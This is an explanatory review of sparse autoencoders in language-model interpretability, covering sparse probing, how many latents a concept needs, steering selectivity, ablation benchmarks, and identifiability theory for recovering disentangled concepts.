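If a dictionary gives each concept a few latents of its own, sparse readouts should do well when labels are scarce, as they did in the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on real models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which they collected 113 yes-or-no datasets asking, for example, whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Most of their results come from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text.

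Their dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences. The other probes used the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with dictionary probes among the candidates and once without. This simulates adding dictionaries to an existing toolkit.

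With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Dictionary probes also did not improve the average score with as few as two training examples, or with classes as unequal as 5% to 95%. Validation scores are unreliable when training labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so the researchers compared a dictionary probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The dictionary probe again had no advantage, and it often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

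This is evidence against each of these concepts having a few good latents, but it isn't decisive, because the dictionary may have lost information about the concept during reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. Larger k and larger L0 both improved the dictionary probes, while the number of latents in the dictionary mattered little. That is consistent both with concepts being spread over many latents and with dictionaries discarding less information when more latents are active.

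Other studies had reported gains from dictionary probes, in some cases after pooling each latent's activation over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 of their datasets. Pooled dictionary probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token dictionary probes. They won only 8.7% of the time when the baseline could also use every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the positive and negative findings need not conflict, and that the disagreement should not be attributed to pooling alone, because the studies also differ in their selected latents, classifiers and baselines.

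Comparing a full probe with single latents doesn't show how well intermediate numbers of latents predict a concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on all 256 dimensions of a physics model predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for that concept. From these two results, we can't tell whether the concept needs two latents or two hundred.

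### Counting overlapping regions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, count latents differently. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and a group of latents as the set of inputs on which all of its members fire. They then define three increasingly strict kinds of match:

- Detection means that the group fires on the whole concept, whatever else it fires on.
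- Separation means that it also stays silent on all the other data.
- Approximation means that it fits the concept closely even in the surrounding space where there are no data, up to a permitted error.

One ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary divides the concept from everything else. Several latents together can cut out a region with many sides, but that region always contains the straight line between any two of its points. If one concept forms a ring around another, no group of ReLU latents can separate the ring this way, because any such region that covers the ring also covers its middle. A weighted sum of latents doesn't have this limit, because it can add latents that fire on opposite sides of the ring.

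The researchers tested trained dictionaries on ten classes of photographs from Imagenette and on Yelp review sentences with one to five stars. They ranked the latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the concept's examples that activate it). For each N up to 20, they scored the inputs shared by the top N latents, and they recorded the smallest N that gave the best score. In one ReLU dictionary, the F1 for tench, a fish, rose from 0.446 with one latent to 0.768 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.541 with one latent to 0.590 with three.

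In the ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from several latents. When Top-K dictionaries were also included, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K latent. That latent may be no simpler than a group of ReLU latents, because it fires only if its score is among the k largest, which depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have the scores 1, x + 2 and −x + 2. The latent with the constant score fires at x = −2 and at x = 2 but not at x = 0, where both other scores are higher. One Top-K latent can thus compute something that would take several ReLU latents.

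The best group size also rose with L0. For dictionaries of the same width, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.76 to 0.82, depending on the dataset and the type of dictionary. Zhang and colleagues explain that latents in very sparse dictionaries cover different parts of a concept, so requiring two to fire together loses examples, while the broad latents in dense dictionaries have to be combined with many others to become selective. For Top-K dictionaries, part of the correlation follows from the method, since a group with more than k members can never fire.

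These counts can't substitute for the number of predictors in a linear readout. In the dog-breed example, no two latents fire together, so the method would choose one latent, while a linear readout adds up all ten. The counts also depend on how latents are selected. On artificial data, ranking latents by F1 came close to the best score of an exhaustive search but needed more latents.

A concept can also need several latents because it was missing from the dictionary's training data. In one experiment, a single Top-K latent recognised photographs of tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included such photographs. When the researchers left them out, the best combination of latents reached 0.80 by reusing latents learned from other classes.

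### Latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents without starting from a labelled concept. They recorded which latents fired on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fired by the number on which at least one did. They then dropped the weak links between latents and examined the remaining clusters.

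One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to variants such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activate a mixture, with the "some" latent stronger than the "all" latent in "many of" and weaker in "almost all of". A readout can detect a quantity phrase from the central latent alone, but it has to compare at least two of the others to estimate how large a share the phrase describes. The number of predictors needed therefore depends on what the label measures, even within one small cluster.

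In GPT-2 Small, a cluster of five latents fires inside social media web addresses. Their relative strengths change with a character's position in the last part of the address, so the latents carry a graded quantity as a group.

Clarke and colleagues chose their examples from clusters that looked interpretable, so the examples don't show how common such clusters are. Clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew, and most latents could still be interpreted individually.

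### Finding the cause of a high count

The same high count can have several causes, and they call for different tests.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Units also follow other concepts, and the readout cancels these out | Keep the target concept fixed, vary the others and see whether the units change |
| Spreading over subtypes | Each unit is precise but finds only some of the positive examples | Check whether the units fire on different examples |
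| Several dimensions | The values of the concept form a shape, such as a circle, in the space of the units | Plot the group's main directions of variation and test whether any rotation splits them into independent parts |
| A vague or composite label | Each unit matches a simpler property | Label the simpler properties and probe for each with k = 1 |
| Noise averaging | Units carry the same signal with different errors | Average one unit over paraphrases and compare it with several units on one text |

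Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, only one of which fires on the name of any given athlete. A probe for "athlete" therefore needs several neurons, and their lack of overlap shows that each covers a different subtype of the concept. Overlap is less informative because it can arise in two ways. A probe for living female footballers might need one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing football, and all three would fire together on the positive examples, just as the three mixed neurons do on "social security". Testing the neurons on other people and other text distinguishes the two cases, because the neuron for women should fire on women in general, while a mixed neuron fires on unrelated phrases.

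Precision and recall help narrow down the cause. A unit with high precision and low recall probably represents something more specific than the label. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit either represents a broader concept or mixes several concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found this second pattern in all their compound-word neurons.

Sometimes a label is clear to people but doesn't match what the model represents. In 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that match the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of words starting with that letter. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for b also fired on getBean and listBox, which suggests a concept closer to "b near the start of a word or word part". Adding more latents to a first-letter probe would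 improve it by correcting for the difference between this concept and the label.

Noise averaging can produce a long list even when every unit is a decent copy of the concept. Suppose each unit is the concept, with variance 1, plus an independent error with variance v. The average of k units has an error variance of v/k, so the best readout explains

k / (k + v)

of the concept's variance. If v is 1, one unit explains 50%, four explain 80% and nine explain 90%. Each new unit helps, with smaller and smaller gains, and the curve never quite reaches 100%.

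A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so this "noise" comes from other properties of the text, which are unlabelled concepts mixed in with the one being read. The paraphrase test only shows whether the errors depend on wording. If they persist across paraphrases, they probably come from some property of the content, and labelling more concepts may reveal which one.

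### What a long list of predictors costs

A short list of latents makes failures easier to trace. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent didn't fire on the French version at all. With 128 latents, someone would have to repeat such checks for each one and then work out how their errors combine.

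Automatic descriptions of latents make this faster but are sometimes wrong. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was about the names of researchers. An auditor who removed latents based on their descriptions could discard a good predictor. Still, in two of three tests, cutting a probe from eight latents to the one with the most relevant description improved its score on shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052. In the third test, which was to identify whether historical figures were politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight.

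More predictors also give a readout more ways to fit errors in its labels. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and scored them against the vote. A single latent, a probe on 128 latents and logistic regression on the full activations had similar overall accuracy. On the sentences where the vote disagreed with the original label, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. Since the overall scores were similar, the single latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

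Using many units to read a concept does little harm when the aim is only to predict, labels are plentiful and accurate, and new data resemble the training data. Averaging many noisy units can then help. Even for an audit, the number of units matters less than whether each has a clear meaning. Ten latents that each represent one dog breed are easy to check, and if the readout keeps missing poodles, the auditor can start with the poodle latent.

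## Whether changing one latent changes one concept

Changing a latent that predicts only one concept can still change two. Take the code (z₁, z₁ + z₂) again, where z₁ is tense and z₂ is sentiment, and suppose the later layers of the network read both concepts correctly, taking tense from the first unit and sentiment from the second unit minus the first. The first unit predicts tense perfectly and carries no information about sentiment. But raising it by 1 while leaving the second unit alone makes the later layers read tense as 1 higher and sentiment as 1 lower. Raising the second unit alone changes only sentiment, even though that unit is an imperfect predictor of sentiment because it also depends on tense.

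Suppose the units u are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts z, so that u = Lz. The nonzero entries in row i of L show which concepts unit i responds to, and those in column i of L⁻¹ show which concepts change when someone changes only unit i. The two sets match if L only reorders and rescales the concepts, but they can differ if L mixes them.

The disentanglement score D gives some indication of the side effect in this small code, because the readout for sentiment has to use the first unit. In a dictionary with far more latents than concepts, the readout can often use another latent, so D can be high while the side effect remains. To find out what a latent controls, researchers have to steer it, which means setting it to a chosen value while the network runs and seeing what changes.

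### Reading and steering the same four concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested prediction and control on the same dictionaries. Their grammar produced sentences such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is active, present tense, positive and scientific. The four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) were independent by default. To correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, they added extra sentences with both values to the training data.

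They trained several kinds of dictionary on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Besides ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, they used SpADE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences. They used supervised linear probes to measure what was achievable with labels. Each probe detected its own concept almost perfectly from the middle layer and did no better than chance on the other concepts.

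When concepts were read from their latents, the dictionaries scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. They scored low only on completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. The ReLU dictionaries spread concepts the most. Sparse probes on them were still improving at 50 latents, while probes on the other kinds levelled off at about ten. The ReLU dictionaries were also barely sparse, with 40% to 50% of their latents active on a typical input, compared with less than 3% for Top-K.

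Based on these scores, the researchers expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, the likely reason would be that one latent out of many was too weak to change its concept.

For each concept value, such as past tense or science, they picked the latent that correlated best with it. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data, decoded the latents into an activation vector and continued running the model from there. They added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the result. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

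Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the latent for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out every value of the concept that i belongs to, so the scores for science don't include the other domains. Selectivity is high when changing a latent changes its own concept much more than it changes the others. Independence is high when a concept responds much more to its own latent than to the latents for other concepts. Either score can exceed 1 because the denominator excludes the target's own change. The table gives the means.

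| Dictionary | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

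Steering raised the target concept but failed because it also changed the other concepts. The researchers had guessed that it would fail by not raising the target.

The selectivity scores are easy to misread because the denominator is a sum over unrelated concept values. The same dictionary would probably score lower if the researchers had labelled more concepts. There are eleven concept values, each with seven to nine unrelated ones, so a latent that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average unrelated value moves about 40% to 50% as much as the target. At 0.84, it moves 13% to 17% as much. The side effects are therefore large for the ReLU dictionaries and fairly modest for the best Top-K dictionary. Some side effects count twice, because a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present.

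Some individual cases were much cleaner than the averages. The best independence score for a single concept value was 1.67, and the best selectivity score for a single latent was 1.29, both with SSAEs.

The poor results for ReLU may be due more to the number of active latents than to the ReLU itself. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty with an otherwise identical one trained with a squared penalty, which doesn't push latents to exactly zero. Steering reached its target about equally well with both, but with the squared penalty it caused up to 4.9 times as much movement relative to non-target classes.

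### Effects that add up and still spill over

One possible explanation for the side effects is that latents interfere with one another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two latents separately, adding up their effects on a concept, and comparing the total with the effect of steering both at once. The total explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the actual changes for science and for positive sentiment across the dictionaries, both models and both levels of correlation.

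A small table shows how effects can add up exactly without being selective. The entries are changes in log-odds.

| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the tense latent | +2 | +1 |
| Steer the sentiment latent | +1 | +2 |

Suppose each of two latents raises its own concept by 2 and the other concept by 1. If steering both latents raises each concept by 3, the effects are perfectly additive, even though each latent moves the wrong concept half as much as the right one. Any other four effects would also pass the additivity test, as long as the joint effect on each concept equaled the sum of the separate effects. Selectivity requires each latent's effect on the wrong concept to be close to zero.

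The researchers tested a property they call disjointness, which they describe as latents acting on separate subspaces without interacting. Additivity is evidence that the latents don't interact, but not that they act on separate subspaces. In the table, both latents act on the same two concepts.

Conversely, two latents can each be perfectly selective when steered alone but fail the additivity test. For example, the sentiment latent might have no effect on tense by itself but cancel the tense latent's effect when someone steers both.

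Additive side effects can in principle be cancelled. Given the effects in the table above, steering the tense latent by 2 units and the sentiment latent by −1 changes tense by 4 − 1 = 3 and sentiment by 2 − 2 = 0. If the code is entangled, changing one concept cleanly can take several latents, just as reading one out can take several predictors, and someone has to measure the whole table of effects first. It would take a separate experiment to show that corrections measured on one set of sentences still work on others.

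### How hard to push

Steering at five times the highest activation in the training data may take the activations far outside the range that the later layers and the final probes were trained on, so some of the side effects could come from the strength of the steering.

Weaker steering might not reduce side effects relative to the intended effect, though. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses a standard approximation for small changes, in which adding α times a latent's direction d to the activations changes any later quantity by about α times the dot product of d with that quantity's gradient. Under this approximation, halving α halves both the intended effect and the side effects, so their ratio stays the same. Side effects that remain at small α come from the direction itself. Mueller and colleagues tested additivity at five strengths,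 from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation, but their selectivity scores are for the strongest setting, so we can't tell from those scores how much of the problem comes from overshooting.

Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models by adding a fixed multiple of each latent's direction, and measured the side effects. The effect on the output often varied with the context, and steering also changed other latents in a later layer. Statistics available before steering, such as how crowded the latent's direction was, partly predicted which latents would have fewer side effects. The best predictor differed between models, and the predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B.

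Crowding also makes it hard to compare latents at a single strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a latent with many similar directions around it can change the model's behaviour at a much lower strength than an isolated one. So the same multiple of the highest activation may be too strong for one latent and too weak for another.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

Another objection is that Mueller and colleagues steered the latent that best detected each concept, when a different latent might control the concept better. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the same latent rarely does both well.

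For each latent, they projected its decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt and measured how much the probability of the best-ranked listed token rose, adjusting for its rank.

Most of 6,800 randomly chosen latents from two Gemma 2 models had a high input score or a high output score or neither, but not both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. One latent from layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" from layer 22 had an output score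 of 0.81, and steering moderately with it produced a readable sentence about a girl's hair.

Selecting latents by output score made steering more effective. Without a filter, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the listed tokens. With only the highest-scoring latents, they contained 1.1 to 1.4. The researchers also used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instructions. Here are some of the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

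| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents without a filter, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's original figures. Relative to their own rerun, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the latents that pass, so it leaves out concepts that no latent in the dictionary controlled well. Output scores still clearly help to choose among latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that picking the latents most correlated with a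 behaviour is a poor way to control it.

None of this shows that better-chosen latents are more selective. The AxBench scores don't measure whether a text about hair also changed tense or became more negative. Mueller and colleagues tested selectivity using latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final probe, calculated as each latent's activation times the slope of the probe's score with respect to that activation. The steering effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing latents by the size of their effect on the target concept does not rule out those that also affect other concepts.

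The objection is still partly valid, because most of Mueller and colleagues' dictionaries came from the middle layer. Arad and colleagues found low values for both scores in the middle layers of Gemma 2, so a later layer might have offered better latents to steer. In Mueller and colleagues' pilot experiments, however, dictionaries other than SSAEs tended to be worse at both disentanglement and steering when trained on the final layer. Layers between the middle and the end would be a better test.

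### Supervised dictionaries as a standard of comparison

The experiment had only four concepts and used text generated from a grammar. Having few concepts should make separation easier, so it doesn't explain the side effects. The artificial text is a more serious limitation, because the steering scores in the table are for dictionaries trained only on the grammar's sentences. The table also lacks a supervised direction for comparison. Moving a model's activations towards fantasy may also move them towards the past tense, because the model learned from real stories that the two go together. Any direction for fantasy, including a supervised one, would then have the same side effect.

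Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made this kind of comparison on a task researchers already understood well. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it must supply the name Mary. Earlier work had found that the model relies on three properties of the sentence: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two names first appear.

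The researchers built a supervised dictionary from average activations. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the mean activation over all sentences with that recipient, minus the mean over all sentences. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They compared each edited activation with the activation from a real sentence that differed only in the recipient. An edit was accurate if the model predicted the same next word with either activation.

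For sparse autoencoders, they allowed each edit to remove one latent and add another, and they measured how much of the original activation the edit replaced. This measurement is necessary because a dictionary could have a separate latent for every combination of properties, such as tense and sentiment. Swapping one latent for another would then always be enough to change one property, but it would overwrite all the others too.

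Standard ReLU autoencoders were much worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-K and Gated autoencoders came close to it, which is good evidence that an unsupervised method can find usable controls. They did best when the researchers picked whichever latents brought the activation closest to the real one, and less well when the researchers picked the latents that most clearly matched the names. So here too, the latents that best detected a concept weren't always the best for controlling it.

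This success depended on favourable conditions. The autoencoders had trained on the task's sentences, and the Top-K versions used three active latents, matching the number of properties. ReLU autoencoders did even worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task's sentences. The sentences also followed templates, and Makelov and colleagues chose the properties in advance.

### Removing a concept instead of adding it

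Steering one latent can succeed even if many others also carry the concept, because a strong enough push on one may outweigh the rest. Removing a concept is harder because it requires finding every latent that carries it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases two new tests of disentanglement on setting latents to zero.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training biographies include male professors and female nurses but no female professors or male nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers find the latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, set them to zero and test the biased classifier on a balanced set. The score is

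(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the balanced set and A_best belongs to a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier scores 70%, the best one 95% and the repaired one 80%, the score is 10/25 = 0.4. Removing too few gender latents leaves the bias in place, while removing latents that also carry profession damages the classifier.

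Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as five professions. The researchers remove the latents that matter most for one class and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted classes minus the average fall for the others. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and each other probe's by 2, the difference for that class is 0.28.

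Both tests apply linear probes to the edited activations without running the rest of the model. They measure whether the probes can still detect a concept after the edit, so they provide less evidence than steering experiments about what the model would then write.

The researchers evaluated more than 200 autoencoders, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to about 1,000. Their main results come from Gemma-2-2B, with 20 latents removed. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. They did best on both disentanglement tests in the usual range of L0, but worse than Top-K SAEs on the older standard of reconstruction accuracy at a given L0.

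Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation for this reversal. A dictionary can use one fewer active latent when a specific latent also represents what a general one would. If the latent for poodles already includes what all dogs have in common, the latent for dogs doesn't need to activate on poodles. This improves reconstruction at a given L0, but it prevents the concept of a dog from being removed by changing only a few latents. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has too few latents to cover every breed, so it is more likely to keep the general latent for dogs.

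The effect of dictionary size fits this explanation. As dictionaries grew, spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU autoencoders also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although their scores remained the lowest. Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on this test in the smaller model Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

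High scores on such tests don't prove that the model learned the concepts during training. Autoencoders trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than those trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because probes on the random model start at much lower accuracy.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with RAVEL, a test of factual editing also in the benchmark. It measures whether someone can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. Autoencoders with parts frozen at or near random values scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

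But when Makelov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's decoder at random values, its edits became much worse. The results probably differ because the tests allow different numbers of latents to be used. Makelov and colleagues swapped one latent for another. RAVEL selects the latents to transfer by training on the right answers, with no fixed limit on how many, and a large enough set of random directions can approximate almost any change. A test of control therefore tells us more about individual latents if only a few can be used.

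### The same latent in different sentences

Most of these scores are averages over many inputs, so a latent can score well and still behave differently from one sentence to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. They used three dictionaries of 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B.

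To change a city's country, RAVEL's selection procedure had picked 12,900 latents in the ReLU dictionary, 2,828 in Top-K and 3,654 in Matryoshka. A single edit need not involve all of them, because different cities can use different latents. Of those active in enough contexts to analyse, very few had a consistent effect in one direction when removed.

| Dictionary | Latents analysed | Consistent single direction | Some simple structure |
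|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, were even less consistent. A latent that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words in a prompt and output the label that earlier examples had paired with them. Removing nine Top-K latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet none of the nine Top-K latents had a single consistent direction of effect.

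This requirement is stricter than selectivity. A latent for France could fail it even if removing the latent made "France" less likely in every sentence, because the removal might also make "Spain" more likely in one context and "Japan" in another. Removing the latent would reliably suppress "France", but nobody could predict from the latent alone which country the model would name instead.

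## How the data limit what can be separated

Some concepts stay mixed however carefully someone builds the dictionary, because the data contain too little evidence about where one concept ends and another begins. A method that works without labels has only a collection of inputs or activations, and even an unlimited number of them would reveal only their distribution. If two lists of concepts would produce exactly the same distribution, no such method can determine which list is right. For some kinds of data, there is always another list that would produce the same distribution.

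### Rotations that leave no trace

Suppose that tense (z₁) and sentiment (z₂) were graded concepts, independent of each other and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density would be

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint density of the concepts z₁ and z₂ depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so a plot of many sentences is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees replaces the concepts with two even mixtures, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Since u₁² + u₂² equals z₁² + z₂², the mixtures have the same density as the concepts.

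If the network computes its activations as x = Az, they also equal (AQ⁻¹)(Qz), where Q is the rotation. Someone who has only x has no reason to prefer z to Qz, and collecting more sentences doesn't help. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Means and covariances describe a normal distribution completely, and with 100 concepts there are 5,050 covariances, too few to determine the 10,000 entries of A.

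Assuming equal variances loses little generality. Unequal variances would stretch the cloud along the true axes, but this would help identify those axes only if we knew that A had not caused the stretching.

The version of tense and sentiment with values of +1 and −1 doesn't have this problem. Its four combinations are the corners of a square, and a rotated square looks different. The sum and difference of the two concepts are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is always zero when the other isn't. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this by searching for the directions along which the data are least normally distributed, since adding independent variables usually makes the result closer to normal. For variables with variance 1, the average fourth power is 3 for a normal variable, 1 for tense and 2 for the even mixture u₁, so the mixture is closer to normal than tense is.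 Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that independence determines the concepts in a linear mixture up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one concept is normal.

Sparse concepts also have distributions that are far from normal. The same review describes dictionary learning as nearly the same model as ICA, except that it has more components than observed variables and allows for noise. The use of sparsity in sparse autoencoders is therefore mathematically sound, as long as the network's concepts are sparse and combine linearly.

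### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixtures

Non-normality is no longer enough to separate the concepts if they may be mixed nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction that goes back to Darmois in 1952. For example, height and foot length are correlated, but we can compute the percentile of each person's foot length among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and together the two numbers determine foot length. Height and the percentile could therefore be the two independent concepts behind the data. So could foot length and the percentile of height among people with the same foot length, and the construction can also start from any smooth mixture of height and foot length. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result "absurd", because independence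 alone would allow any observed variable to be a true component. Hyvärinen notes in his list of publications that the 1999 paper also offered a solution, which was to restrict the nonlinearity strongly.

Let z be a list of two or more independent concepts with a density. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each entry of f(z) changes with every entry of z. One such function converts each concept to a percentile and then to a normal score, rotates the scores so that all of them mix, and reverses the two conversions. If a decoder g produces the observations from z, then g(f⁻¹(·)) produces the same observations from f(z). A code that is perfectly disentangled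 for z is therefore completely entangled for f(z).

The researchers conclude that learning requires two kinds of assumptions. The method must favour some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the favoured solutions are the true ones.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested existing assumptions by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The models covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. No measure that worked without labels reliably identified the good runs. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset and then used on another matched or beat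 a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time.

The theorem allows any smooth decoder, so it doesn't prove that dictionaries for language models must fail. A sparse autoencoder's decoder is linear and its code is sparse, which rules out most of the rival lists. But these restrictions help only if they are true of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the classical guarantees for dictionary learning need nearly orthogonal directions, which correlated concepts make unlikely in large language models. One remedy it describes is to fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder while forcing the directions apart. This makes the concepts easier to recover, but it changes the network, so it can't show what the original network contained.

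### Evidence that breaks the tie

Even normally distributed concepts can be separated if their distribution changes between settings. Suppose the same network reads news and novels. Both concepts have variance 1 in news, but tense has variance 4 in novels. The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated in news, but their covariance in novels is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Only the true concepts are uncorrelated in both settings.

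Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a similar result for nonlinear mixtures. It requires more settings than concepts, and the settings must differ enough from one another. A setting can be anything the researcher observes, such as a country or a patient. In the simplest models, the method recovers only the square of each concept, so its sign is lost. Time can play the same role as different settings, because concepts that are independent of each other both at the same moment and at every delay must satisfy many more conditions than concepts observed once.

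Pairs of inputs provide another kind of evidence. If two sentences differ only in tense, one unit of the true code changes, but both units of the rotated code change. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that knowing how many concepts differ within each pair, but not which ones, is enough to disentangle the concepts, provided they are independent and the set that stays the same varies enough from pair to pair. Nearby frames of a video are a natural source of such pairs. The researchers trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of robot arm photographs, and the pairs reliably led to disentangled codes, even when the algorithm had to estimate how many concepts had changed.

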